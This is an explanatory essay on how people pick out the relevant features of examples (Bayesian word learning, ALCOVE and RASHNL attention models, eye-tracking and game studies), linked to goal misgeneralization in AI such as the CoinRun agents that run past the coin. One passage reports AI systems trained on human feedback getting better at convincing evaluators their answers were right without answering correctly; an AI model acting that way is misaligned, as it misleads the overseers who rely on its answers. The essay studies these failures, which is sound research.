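# How people learn which features matter, and what that means for AI generalization

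## The problem: several rules fit the same examples

Learning from examples means drawing a general rule from particular cases. A child does this when working out what a word refers to, a doctor when connecting a symptom with a disease, and a machine-learning system when adjusting itself until its outputs fit its training data. Examples always have many features, and the learner has to find out which ones matter to the rule. Psychologists have long studied how people do this. Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from causing harm, study the same problem because a system that learns the wrong feature in training may later pursue something its designers never wanted.

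Suppose someone points to three red triangles and calls each one a "zib". A zib might be any red thing, any triangle, or only a red triangle. All three rules fit the examples, but they classify blue triangles and red circles differently. Real words are even more ambiguous. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) gives the example of a child who hears the word "dog" as a Dalmatian named Max runs by. Based on that event alone, the word could refer to all dogs, all mammals, all spotted things, all running things, or the front half of a dog. Yet two- and three-year-olds often learn roughly what such words mean from a handful of examples.

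A *stimulus dimension* is a way examples can differ, such as colour, shape or position. A *cue* is something a learner can use to predict an outcome, either a feature that is present or absent or one value on a dimension, such as red. In the zib examples, the outcome is the name. If "zib" means triangle, then redness is a *spurious cue*, one that predicts the outcome in the examples seen but not in later situations. The three examples are *confounded* because the relevant cue and the spurious cue always occur together in them.

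Training examples for AI can be confounded too. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained an image classifier on photographs where every wolf had snow around it. The classifier then labelled an animal a wolf if the picture contained snow and a husky if it didn't, whatever the animal looked like.

When several rules fit the same examples, something else must lead a learner to prefer one. Computer scientists use the neutral term *inductive bias* for this. Tom Mitchell, quoted in *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025), used "bias" for "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples, and argued that consistency alone is never enough. But a bias can favor a bad rule. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* points out that among the rules that fit the examples, at least one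 always gets every new case wrong. If zibs are triangles, one such rule is that a zib is either one of the three objects already seen or anything that is not a triangle.

### Why more of the same examples do not help

It is tempting to think that enough data would settle the matter. Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, shows why it need not. For two competing rules the formula takes a simple form, which Griffiths and Yuille (2011), in *Technical Introduction*, set out:

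posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are how much more probable the learner considers the first rule than the second before seeing any data. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the data if the first rule is true, divided by their probability if the second is true. Griffiths and Yuille illustrate this with two coins, one that lands heads half the time and one that lands heads 90% of the time. Someone picks a coin at random, flips it ten times and gets ten heads. The odds were even before the flips and are now about 357 to 1 in favor of the biased coin, because ten heads in a row are about 357 times as probable with that coin as with the fair one.

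Suppose a learner starts out thinking "zib" is four times as likely to mean "triangle" as "red thing." Under either rule, a red triangle is certain to be called "zib," so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1, even after a thousand red triangles. If speakers never misnamed things, a single red circle called "zib" would refute the triangle rule. Even if they misnamed things one time in twenty, that circle would be 19 times as probable under the red rule as under the triangle rule, and the odds would shift from 4 to 1 for "triangle" to nearly 5 to 1 for "red thing."

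The learner can still make predictions when several rules fit the examples. In Xu and Tenenbaum's model, the probability that a name applies to a new object is the sum of the probabilities of all the rules that cover both the object and the examples. If "triangle" and "red thing" are the only possible rules, our learner gives a blue triangle a probability of 0.8 and a red circle 0.2. Those numbers come from the learner's prior. Experiments therefore often train a learner on cues that occur together and then test it on items that separate them, because its responses to the new items reveal its bias.

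The argument requires both rules to make the examples equally probable, and two rules can fit every example without doing so. The third candidate, "red triangle", fits the same examples as the two broader rules but makes them more probable. If a toy box holds twelve triangles and twelve red things, including four red triangles, and zibs are triangles, then three zibs drawn at random, with each put back before the next draw, will all be red only once in 27 times. If zibs are red triangles, it happens every time. The examples therefore favor the narrow rule over each of the broad ones by a factor of 27. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the *size principle*, and use it to explain why someone who hears four different Dalmatians called "feps" will suspect that the word means Dalmatian, though "dog" fits just as well. The examples don't favor "triangle" over "red thing" or the reverse, because each covers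 twelve toys. The narrow rule's advantage also depends on how the examples were chosen. If the speaker pointed at red triangles only because nothing else was within reach, the examples would have been red triangles under any of the three rules, so the narrow rule gains nothing.

A learner also needs a prior that favours some rules over others. Xu and Tenenbaum consider a learner that gives equal prior probability to every possible set of objects. By the size principle, the best candidate is then always the set containing only the objects already seen, so the learner never generalizes. People evidently have preferences. Xu and Tenenbaum cite a 1988 experiment in which two-year-olds extended a new name to objects of the same shape rather than to those of the same texture, size or colour.

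Xu and Tenenbaum's Bayesian account describes which inferences the evidence and prior knowledge support. It leaves open what mental process produces those inferences, so it doesn't imply that people work out Bayes' rule in their heads. A neural network likewise contains no list of rules with odds assigned to them. Shah and colleagues describe the problem in terms of functions, where two settings of a network's weights may both do well on the training data yet behave differently on new data. Which one training produces depends on the model's inductive biases and on chance, such as the random values its weights start with.

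### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration in AI uses a video game. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the agent to collect more reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents this way on CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level, must get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a few sequences of moves. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

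Once the agents were good at the game, the researchers put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward had been correct all along, because no agent ever earned a point for reaching the end without the coin. But in every training level, an agent following the rule "go to the end" earned the same reward as one following "get the coin".

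"Go to the end" is ambiguous, since it could mean reaching the wall or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues separated the two by making the wall permeable. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached one. The agent also had a critic, a component that estimates future reward and guides the training of the component that acts. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and those values did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was in view. So the two components learned different wrong rules, even though they were trained together on the same levels.

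The coin had at most a weak influence on the agents. An agent heading right will sometimes bump into a coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real one somewhat less often. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not it could see the coin.

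Agents trained with the coin placed at random in only 2% of levels went for it far more reliably, as one would expect from the argument about odds.

Langosco and colleagues also ran a version of the zib problem. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, generalizing by colour rather than shape. Its training didn't determine which feature was correct. More recent work, such as *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), tries to predict from an agent's training history which goal it will pursue.

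### Failures of goal and failures of capability

*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a system competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. This differs from the more familiar failure, in which a system stops performing competently when it meets something new. The unintended goal is called a *proxy goal*, and pursuing it earned about the same reward during training as pursuing the intended one. In CoinRun, the proxy goal was moving right.

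An example from Shah and colleagues shows both failures in one agent. The agent moved through a 3D world with many obstacles and earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes. In training it often had a partner, a bot that visited the spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow that partner. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing sensible, which is a failure of capability. When they instead gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it avoided the obstacles as well as before but followed the partner from penalty to penalty, although it could observe the rewards it was getting. Because it followed so competently, it scored far worse than an agent moving at random would have.

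Langosco and colleagues gave the distinction a formal definition. They take a path τ that an agent follows through its environment and compute its probability in two ways:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The upper sum runs over possible reward functions R. For each R, it multiplies the probability that something pursuing R would take this path by a prior η for R. The lower sum does the same for "devices", fixed ways of behaving that need not aim at anything. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the reward in the new environment is low and p_agent is, on average, greater than p_device. In a small grid world where the calculation was feasible, it gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy that walked to the goal's old location was an agent, and 0.07 for a policy that got stuck when its starting point changed. The sums soon become intractable in larger environments,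 and it is hard to say what the prior over goals should be. The definition also doesn't specify how low a "low" reward is, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes.

Shah and colleagues' definition is looser and covers any learning system. A model misgeneralizes its goal if, in the new setting, it has the capabilities needed for the intended goal but its behaviour fits a different one. They provisionally count a model as capable of a task if it needs only a little further tuning to do it well. The model need not represent a goal internally or want anything. One of their examples involves no reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of the unknowns in a sum and then gives the answer. Every sum had exactly two unknowns, so the dialogues fit both the rule "ask for whatever you do not know"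 and the rule "ask something before you answer". When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher asked what 6 was.

Goal misgeneralization is easily confused with goal misspecification, in which the designers reward the wrong thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin as its example of misgeneralization. It illustrates misspecification with an experiment in which feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were right, but no better at answering correctly. The remedy for misspecification is a better reward. The reward in CoinRun was already correct, but the situations that produced it varied too little.

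This problem is quite general. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an intended and an unintended objective that have exactly the same optimal policies in every training situation. In some situation outside training, however, any policy that is optimal for the unintended objective does very badly on the intended one. If training can return any capable agent that is optimal in training, it can return one that misgeneralizes. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens, and real training processes favour some agents over others. Langosco and colleagues think the outcome depends mostly on this inductive bias, and they expect agents to learn a proxy when it is simpler than the intended goal or brings more frequent reward. The demonstrations are also a poor guide to how often misgeneralization happens, since Shah and colleagues say they designed many of theirs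 to produce it.

A person playing CoinRun would probably go for the coin from the first level. That might be because people know from other games what coins are for, or because a lone bright object stands out. This raises two central questions. How do people choose among rules that fit the same examples? And would a machine that chose the same way be more likely to learn the goal its designers intended?

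## The view that people learn what to attend to

One account of how people choose among rules is that they have learned from feedback which dimensions are useful. Psychologists use the term *selective attention* for giving some dimensions or cues more influence than others on learning and response. (This is different from the attention layers in some neural networks.) On this account, a person who has often found shape useful in naming objects gives it extra weight when the three red triangles appear, and so takes "zib" to mean triangle. Robert Nosofsky, John Kruschke and other psychologists have built mathematical models of this idea that predict how many errors people will make at each stage of training.

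### Why ignoring a dimension speeds learning

If people can learn to ignore a dimension, they should learn categories best when one dimension is irrelevant. *Models of Attentional Learning* (Kruschke, 2009) describes evidence for this from experiments with rectangles that vary in height and in the position of a short line inside them. In a *filtration* task, only the line's position determines the category. In a *condensation* task, the boundary between the categories runs diagonally, so learners have to combine height and position. People learn the filtration categories much faster. Attention can explain the difference, because a learner who ignores height can apply what they learn from one rectangle to rectangles of every height. Resemblance alone can't account for it, since members of the same category are slightly more alike in the condensation task.

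Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins published the classic experiment on this question in 1961. Their method uses eight objects, such as every combination of two shapes, two colours and two sizes, divided into two categories of four. Every possible division has one of six logical structures. In Type I, a single dimension determines the category. For example, all the squares are in one category and all the triangles in the other. In Type II, two dimensions matter, but only in combination. Black squares and white triangles might form one category, and white squares and black triangles the other, with size irrelevant. In Type IV, all three dimensions matter. One category might contain every object that has at least two of the features large, black and square. Types III and V also depend on all three dimensions, and in Type VI stating the rule amounts to listing the objects.

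Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins found that people learned Type II faster than Type IV, although a learner who went by overall resemblance should find Type IV easier. Type IV looks like the more natural category because it has a typical member, the large black square, which the other members resemble. Type II has no such member. Each object has three close neighbours, each differing from it in exactly one feature. In Type II, two of the three always belong to the opposite category. The same is true of the less typical objects in Type IV, but the large black square is in the same category as all three of its neighbours. Shepard and his colleagues suggested that people learned Type II faster by concentrating on the two dimensions that mattered.

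Only six people took part in that study. *Comparing modes of rule-based classification learning* (Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues, 1994) repeated it with 120 students, each of whom learned two of the six problems with feedback after every answer. Training stopped when a student had classified 32 objects in a row correctly, or after 400 trials. Including those last 32, students needed an average of 44 trials for Type I, 85 for Type II and 127 for Type IV. Types III and V took about as long as Type IV, and Type VI took longest. The difference between Types II and IV appeared early, with error rates of 16% and about 30% in the second block of 16 trials.

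### From attention to choices

Nosofsky's *generalized context model*, which dates from the mid-1980s, shows how ignoring a dimension could have this effect. It assumes that people remember individual examples and judge a new object by its similarity to them:

similarity = exp(−c × Σ wᵢ × dᵢ)

P(A) = S_A / (S_A + S_B)

Here dᵢ is the difference between two objects on dimension i, and wᵢ is the attention weight on that dimension. The weights add up to 1. The constant c sets how steeply similarity falls as objects grow more different. S_A is the new object's total similarity to all the remembered members of category A, S_B is the same for category B, and P(A) is the probability that the person chooses A.

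Suppose shape determines an object's name, and a learner remembers one red triangle, called a "zib", and one blue circle, called a "dax". The learner then sees a blue triangle, which differs from the zib by 1 in colour and from the dax by 1 in shape. With c = 2 and weights of 0.5 on each dimension, its similarity to both is exp(−1), or 0.37, and the probability of "zib" is 0.50. With a weight of 0.9 on shape and 0.1 on colour, its similarity to the zib is exp(−0.2), or 0.82, and its similarity to the dax is exp(−1.8), or 0.17. The probability of "zib" rises to about 0.83, though the learner remembers the same two objects.

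The same arithmetic can reverse the order of Types II and IV. For a learner with all eight objects in memory, c = 5 and equal weights on the three dimensions, the average probability of a correct answer is 0.73 for Type II and 0.80 for Type IV. If the learner moves all the weight onto the two dimensions relevant to Type II, the Type II figure rises to 0.86. Such a shift doesn't help with Type IV, because all three dimensions are relevant. The reversal requires a fairly high c. At c = 2, Type IV stays slightly ahead even after the Type II learner shifts the weight.

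Nosofsky showed in 1984 that the model orders all six types correctly if people come to distribute their attention optimally. But the model takes the attention weights as given, and a theory of learning has to explain where they come from.

### How ALCOVE learns the weights

Kruschke's *ALCOVE* supplied a learning process. ALCOVE is a small three-layer neural network. Each input unit holds the object's value on one dimension, and each dimension has its own attention strength. The middle layer has one unit for each training example. The more the object resembles that example, according to the similarity formula above, the more active the unit becomes. Association weights connect these units to output units, one for each category. The more active a category's output unit is compared with the others, the more likely the network is to choose that category.

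Then comes the feedback. The difference between the output that a category should have had and the output it did have is the *prediction error*. ALCOVE uses it to change the associations and the attention strengths at the same time, by gradient descent, which means taking a small step in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. Working out that direction from the formulas gives two rules:

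change in association between example j and category k = rate × errorₖ × activationⱼ

change in attention to dimension i = −rate × Σⱼ (Σₖ errorₖ × associationₖⱼ) × activationⱼ × c × dᵢⱼ

The inner sum in the second rule is positive if example j pushes the outputs in the right direction. Attention to every dimension where that example differs from the present object then decreases, which makes the two more similar. If the example pushes the outputs in the wrong direction, attention to those dimensions increases and the two become less similar.

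In the blue triangle example, suppose earlier training has given the red triangle an association of 1 with "zib" and the blue circle an association of 1 with "dax", both attention strengths are still 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.2. The outputs for "zib" and "dax" are then both 0.37. The feedback is "zib", so the outputs should have been 1 and 0, and the errors are 0.63 and −0.37. The red triangle was helpful and differs from the blue one in colour, so the attention strength for colour falls from 0.50 to 0.41. The blue circle was misleading and differs in shape, so the strength for shape rises from 0.50 to 0.55. Under the choice rule of the generalized context model, these changes in attention alone would raise the probability of "zib" for the next blue triangle from 0.50 to 0.57.

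Because each attention strength belongs to a dimension, ALCOVE can favour height over line position or the reverse, but not a diagonal mixture of the two. It therefore learns filtration faster than condensation, as people do. The second rule also contains the associations, so attention can't shift until some associations have formed. Kruschke showed this in a simulation where most of the examples followed a one-dimensional rule, but two exceptions each appeared four times as often as any rule-following example. ALCOVE did better on the exceptions at first, while it was mainly building associations. Later its attention moved away from the irrelevant dimension, and it did better on the rule-following examples than on the exceptions.

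Nosofsky and colleagues fitted ALCOVE and three other models to their students' learning curves, and ALCOVE came closest overall. One of the others, the configural-cue model, learns an association for every feature and every combination of features but has no mechanism for attending to dimensions. People learn Type II faster than Type III, but this model does the opposite, because three pairs of features reliably signal a given category in Type III and only two pairs do in Type II. People seem to benefit from the two pairs in Type II involving the same two dimensions.

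John Anderson's rational model makes Type II easier than Type IV without learned attention, by sorting similar examples into clusters. Each Type II category splits neatly into two clusters, whereas Types III, IV and V often leave one object in a cluster by itself, which the model takes a long time to learn. But in Anderson's simulations, Type II pulled ahead only around the fifth block of training, while the students were clearly better at it by the second. The course of learning is therefore somewhat better evidence for learned attention than the order of difficulty is.

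A different group of experiments supports the role of prediction error. People learned to sort examples into a rare category and a common one. One feature occurred equally often with each category, yet people who saw only that feature chose the rare category more than half the time. A model that only adds up how often each feature occurred with each category predicts an even split. *Combining Exemplar-Based Category Representations and Connectionist Learning Rules* (Nosofsky, Kruschke and McKinley, 1992) compared models that store examples, networks that learn from error, and ALCOVE, which does both. According to Kruschke, ALCOVE fits the bias towards the rare category at least as well as an earlier error-driven network designed to explain it.

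### What rapid shifts add

ALCOVE adjusts its attention gradually, but people can switch from one dimension to another in a single trial. In 1999, Kruschke and Mark Johansen published a successor called RASHNL, short for "rapid attention shifts and learning", which separates shifting attention from learning to shift it. After feedback, the model first shifts attention away from dimensions that caused error and towards dimensions that reduce it, in several steps within one trial. It then updates its associations using the new allocation of attention. It also stores part of that allocation as a bias for later trials, so a large shift may have little lasting effect if the model doesn't learn it. RASHNL's learning rates fall as training goes on, so that it can stabilize after large early changes.

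Kruschke and Johansen tested a new prediction of the theory. People had to learn which key to press when words such as "peek" or "toll" appeared on a screen alongside words that were irrelevant to the answer. If the words compete for attention, the irrelevant ones should interfere more with learning when they have high *salience*, meaning that they draw attention strongly before any training on the task. Kruschke reports that people did learn more slowly when the irrelevant words were familiar, like "cat", than when they were obscure, like "nabob". RASHNL matched these results and also reproduced the large differences between individuals in which cues they came to use.

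Shifting attention quickly lets a person learn something new without overwriting what old cues already predict. Kruschke and a colleague simulated the evolution of neural networks selected to make as few errors as possible over a lifetime, and the best networks could shift attention quickly. The simulated environment favored flexible attention, because some cues changed slowly and formed a context that determined which of the faster-changing cues mattered. In a related model, EXIT, attention to a cue depends on which other cues are present. Kruschke has applied EXIT to the effects known as blocking and highlighting.

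### Attention that outlasts its task

If people learn what to attend to, and not just which answer goes with which object, their attention should carry over when the task changes. Le Pelley, Mitchell and colleagues (2016) review many experiments that test this in *Attention and associative learning in humans*. In one from 1966, Eimas had children look for a winning chip behind one of two pictures. For some children the picture's colour showed where the chip was, and for others its shape did. The children then moved on to pictures with new colours and shapes, and this time colour was the guide for everyone. Those who had relied on colour before learned faster. Since none of the old colours or shapes reappeared, these children must have carried over something about colour in general rather than what they knew about particular cues.

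Kruschke ran a version in 1996 that changed only which answer went with which object. People first learned a Type II problem, and then the categories switched without warning to a rule based on a single dimension. For some people the new rule used one of the two dimensions that had mattered before, and for others it used the one that had been irrelevant. The first group found the switch much easier. The number of objects to relearn can't explain the difference, because four of the eight changed category in each group. Simple associations between features and answers can't explain it either, because half the objects with any given feature in a Type II problem belong to each category, so no dimension on its own had predicted the answer. ALCOVE shows the same advantage for the previously relevant dimension. As of 2009, nobody had checked whether RASHNL does.

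Attention can also carry over to particular cues. In 2003 Le Pelley and McLaren asked people to predict a fictitious patient's allergic reactions from the foods he had eaten. Some foods reliably predicted which reaction he would have and others were useless. A second patient ate the same foods but had different reactions. Each of his meals combined a food that had been reliable for the first patient with one that had been useless. Both foods now predicted his reaction perfectly, so they were confounded, like redness and triangularity in the zib examples. People still learned more about the food that had been reliable before. When Le Pelley and other researchers later repeated the task with an eye tracker, people also kept looking longer at that food.

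Some of this bias is deliberate. Before the second stage, Mitchell and colleagues told one group that the foods that had mattered so far were unlikely to matter now, and this changed the effect. Le Pelley and colleagues conclude from a wider body of work that a person's history with a cue also affects attention automatically, outside the person's control.

### Where people look, and when

Most of these experiments infer attention from how fast people learn, but eye tracking measures it more directly. Rehder and Hoffman (2003), in *Eyetracking and Selective Attention in Category Learning*, gave 72 students a problem of Type I, II, IV or VI, with 18 on each. They replaced shape, colour and size with three pairs of symbols at the corners of a large triangle on the screen, so that they could tell which dimension a student was looking at. The results matched the theory's predictions. By the end,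 17 of the 18 students on Type I looked only at the one symbol that mattered, and 16 of the 18 on Type II looked almost exclusively at the two that mattered. Students who mastered Types IV and VI looked at all three.

The way students got there fit ALCOVE less well. Fifteen of the 18 Type I students looked at nearly every symbol for a while and then narrowed their gaze to the relevant one, usually within a trial or two. One of them made 12 errors in the first 20 trials, with no sign of improvement, then made no more errors and from trial 22 looked only at the relevant symbol. Of the other three students, one narrowed gradually, one looked at a single symbol throughout, and one looked at all three symbols to the end. The average number of symbols students looked at declined smoothly, which hid how abruptly most of them had shifted.

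Matsuka and Corter, in *Observed attention allocation processes in category learning*, found a similar narrowing without an eye tracker. Their 63 students diagnosed fictitious patients, clicking on a covered table to reveal each symptom. When one kind of symptom determined the diagnosis, students devoted a growing share of their viewing time to it. The share grew because they stopped uncovering the other symptoms, not because they looked at the useful one for longer. Individuals varied widely here too, and some never singled out the useful symptom.

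The timing of attention shifts fits poorly with the theory. Blair, Walshe and colleagues (2011) note in *Rethinking the role of error in attentional learning* that further analyses by Rehder and Hoffman found that people stopped looking at irrelevant dimensions several trials after their errors had dropped. In ALCOVE, errors cause attention to shift, and the shift helps reduce errors. If people keep looking at everything until they have largely stopped making mistakes, they can't have found the rule by narrowing their gaze. They probably found the rule first and then stopped checking the symbols they no longer needed.

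A supporter of ALCOVE could reply that attention can keep shifting after the mistakes stop, because someone who gives the right answer but was only 70% sure of it has still made a prediction error. To test this reply, Blair and colleagues measured how much attention changed after wrong answers and after right ones, and divided the difference by the sum. A score of 1 means that all the change followed wrong answers, and 0 means that wrong and right answers led to equal change. They fitted ALCOVE and RASHNL to the choices of 16 people in a task with two relevant dimensions and one irrelevant one. The fitted models had median scores of 0.76 and 0.67, while the people's eye movements had a median score of 0.03.

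Blair and colleagues found little or no such bias in seven of eight data sets, which covered 384 people altogether. The exception was a task with a single relevant dimension, where the average score was 0.29. Once people knew the rule in that task, their gaze became so steady that hardly any changes followed right answers. In a harder task, where the features that mattered differed from one category to another, the average was slightly below zero because people kept refining where they looked long after they had stopped making errors. Remick's dissertation, *Learning to attend*, aimed to overcome some problems with earlier measurements and did find that gaze responds to error. But Remick attributes this response to competition between cues, not to people gradually learning from error to look selectively.

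Gaze can differ from attention weights because a person can look at a symbol and then disregard it, and neither ALCOVE nor RASHNL was meant to predict eye movements. Rehder and Hoffman considered whether their students might have gradually given the relevant symbol more weight while still looking at all three. If so, the students' answers should have improved gradually too, but for most students they didn't. This is good evidence against the slow adjustment in ALCOVE, at least for a one-dimensional rule. It is weaker evidence against a sudden internal shift, as in RASHNL, followed by a change in gaze a few trials later.

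The eye movements don't fit well with the obvious alternative either, that people test one simple rule after another. Nearly all the Type I students looked at all three symbols, although someone testing a rule about one symbol needs to look only at that one. Rehder and Hoffman suggest that the students may have been testing more complicated rules, or memorizing the examples until they noticed that one symbol always went with the answer.

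Brain imaging gives some independent support for the attention weights themselves. Braunlich and Love (2018), in *Occipitotemporal Representations Reflect Individual Differences in Conceptual Knowledge*, estimated each person's weights from their choices in two earlier experiments with about 20 people each. The more weight a person gave to a dimension such as colour, the more accurately a computer program could identify its value, such as red, from activity in visual areas of that person's brain. The scans came from after people had learned the categories, or from the later part of training, so the result suggests that the weights correspond to something real in a trained person but does little to show whether error produced them.

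### Cues that always occur together

A learner can't use prediction error to work out which of two confounded cues is the relevant one. If ALCOVE is trained only on identical red triangles, the differences dᵢⱼ in its attention rule are all zero, and its attention never changes. If blue circles called "dax" are added, the two attention strengths always change by the same amount, because a red triangle and a blue circle differ as much in colour as in shape. The gap between the strengths therefore stays the same. In the example with weights of 0.9 on shape and 0.1 on colour, that gap makes the probability of "zib" for a blue triangle 0.83, and by the same choice rule it will still be 0.83 after a thousand more red triangles and blue circles.

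The learner's answer then depends on the attention it started with. That attention may come from earlier learning, as with the foods, or from salience. Le Pelley and colleagues describe an experiment by Denton and Kruschke in which people learned which response went with a pair of dot patterns, one green and one red. The green pattern always had few dots. If the red pattern had many, people who later saw the green pattern alone chose the correct response 38% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. If the red pattern also had few dots, they were right 82% of the time. The green pattern predicted the response perfectly in both cases. Attention is a natural explanation, though psychologists have offered others.

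People may also settle on one cue when two are equally good. In a second experiment, Matsuka and Corter gave students two dimensions that each predicted the category perfectly, and most students came to attend mainly to one. If ALCOVE started with equal attention to both, it would keep using them equally. Matsuka and Corter attribute the students' narrower attention to the effort of looking up information. Once one dimension gives the right answer every time, a student gains nothing in training by checking the other, but a student who stops checking it won't notice if the two later indicate different categories.

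## The view that people start with the right expectations

When two cues always occur together, a learner's choice between them depends on the expectations the learner already had. Some researchers think such expectations explain most of people's ability to learn from so few examples. On their view, people already expect distinct objects to matter, similar things to behave alike, causes to stay the same from one occasion to the next, and rules to be simple. Learners then need feedback only to choose among the few rules that fit. In terms of Bayes' rule, their conclusions depend more on the prior than on the data.

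### A video game in disguise

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much such expectations help players by removing them one at a time. They built a platform game in which the player must pick up a key and carry it to a door, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. Most of the other versions changed only how things looked and kept the same layout and shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version. Nobody told them the goal, and the game gave no reward until they reached the door with the key.

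| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Distinct game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Objects given misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| Empty space filled with textures resembling platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
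| The same, with a different texture for every platform and ladder | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Normal-looking ladders that need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| All visual information about objects masked | about 20 | about 40 | about nine times the original |

A person might go for the coin in CoinRun because they know what it is for or simply because they notice it, and these results help to separate the two reasons. Plain blocks still stand out, but players can't tell which one is a key and which is a door. Only 42 of the 120 people who saw plain blocks reached the key before the door, compared with nearly everyone in the original game, and the plain-block version took 2.5 minutes longer. When decoys were added so that the real objects no longer stood out, the game took another 3.4 minutes. Expecting distinct objects to be worth investigating therefore seems to help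 at least as much as knowing what the objects are.

The expectation that things that look alike behave alike mattered about as much. When textures filled the empty space, players took a while to work out which ones they could stand on or climb, but then moved quickly because each texture always meant the same thing. When every platform and ladder had its own texture, they had to keep working out what each one did. Violating players' physical expectations slowed them less. Turning the whole game on its side, or reversing the arrow keys, raised the average time to about 3 minutes.

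With all the visual information masked, people explored almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorizing the game. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. The 20-minute average may therefore understate how hard this version was.

Visual clutter in the disguised games is unlikely to explain most of the human results. Dubey and colleagues tested this by training a reinforcement-learning agent on smaller versions, since the full game was too hard for the agents of the time. Hiding what objects were, adding decoys or filling the empty space made no significant difference to the agent, but removing similarity nearly doubled the number of actions it needed. The researchers attribute this to its convolutional network, a kind of neural network that applies the same pattern detectors across the whole image and so tends to treat similar patches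 alike. The comparison covers only five successful training runs per version.

Strong expectations can also mislead people. In another game, a robot could walk straight to a princess or wander through seemingly empty space that contained hidden rewards. All 30 people tested assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. Ordinary games match people's expectations because designers draw keys and ladders for players who will recognize them.

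Dubey and colleagues suggest that the expectations that mattered most are also the ones infants acquire first. Babies have a basic notion of objects at two months and group things by similarity a few months later, but they recognize particular objects quickly only near age two. One game is weak evidence for ranking expectations by importance. The experiment also measured how fast people found a goal and did not test which of two confounded goals they would have learned.

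### Which cause goes with which effect

Expectations may also help when several causes act at once. Suppose a machine with a round head and long arms builds a robot with a square head and short arms. The machine's round head may have produced the robot's square head or, just as plausibly, its short arms. This single event contains four possible links between causes and effects, and only two are real.

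Prentis and Bakkour, in *Overcoming distortion in multidimensional predictive representation*, studied this problem with a *successor features* model. For each feature, the model records which other features tend to follow, immediately or after several steps, and updates this record after every event. A basic version strengthens real and coincidental links alike. A second version has a bias parameter, b, that runs from 0 to 1 and reduces learning about coincidental links, stopping it completely at b = 1.

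In simulations, the basic version did worse as the chains of causes grew longer. Each coincidental link led to features with coincidental links of their own, so the errors multiplied. The version with b = 1 did about as well as a learner in a world where causes never overlapped. But the simulation gave this version the right bias from the start, so it doesn't show whether people have a similar one.

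Prentis and Bakkour had 100 people assemble "builder" robots from parts so that the builders would produce a target robot. For half the people, each builder part determined a part of the same category in the new robot, so the builder's head determined the new robot's head. For the other half, the categories differed, so a builder's antenna might determine the new robot's arms. Everyone had 72 trials with feedback and 144 without.

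During training, the matching group relied more on the real links, relative to the coincidental ones, than the other group did. Their performance also depended less on how often they had seen a particular target. Prentis and Bakkour take this as evidence of a semantic bias, a tendency to learn links between things whose meanings are related.

Other results fit this interpretation less well. The matching group was no better at handling new combinations of parts, and when the researchers fitted the model to people's choices, b was no higher in that group. A model of random choice described about a quarter of the participants better than any learning model did. Prentis and Bakkour suggest that the task was too simple for the bias to matter much, but that still needs to be tested.

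The journal *eLife* published the paper with three reviews. One reviewer doubted that people start out expecting a machine to resemble what it builds, since machines seldom do. On this reading, participants noticed during the task that heads went with heads and used the pattern from then on, which is close to what the theory of learned attention would predict. A second reviewer thought the experiment concerned matching categories more than meaning, and the third pointed out that building a certain kind of head might well require a versatile arm. In reply, the researchers planned an experiment with longer causal chains, in which they would also ask participants how closely related the parts seemed. For now, the study is better evidence that matching categories help people learn than that people expected the match beforehand.

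### Goals that reduce to one feature

People can also expect goals to follow simple rules. Molinaro and Collins (2025), in *Reward Function Compression Facilitates Goal-Dependent Reinforcement Learning*, studied how people learn from outcomes that have value only because someone has called them goals. A reward function is a rule that assigns a value to each outcome. They propose that people first keep a list of these goals in working memory, which holds a small amount of information for immediate use. If the goals have something in common, people can replace the list with a short rule, such as "purple figures are goals", which leaves more working memory for the rest of the task.

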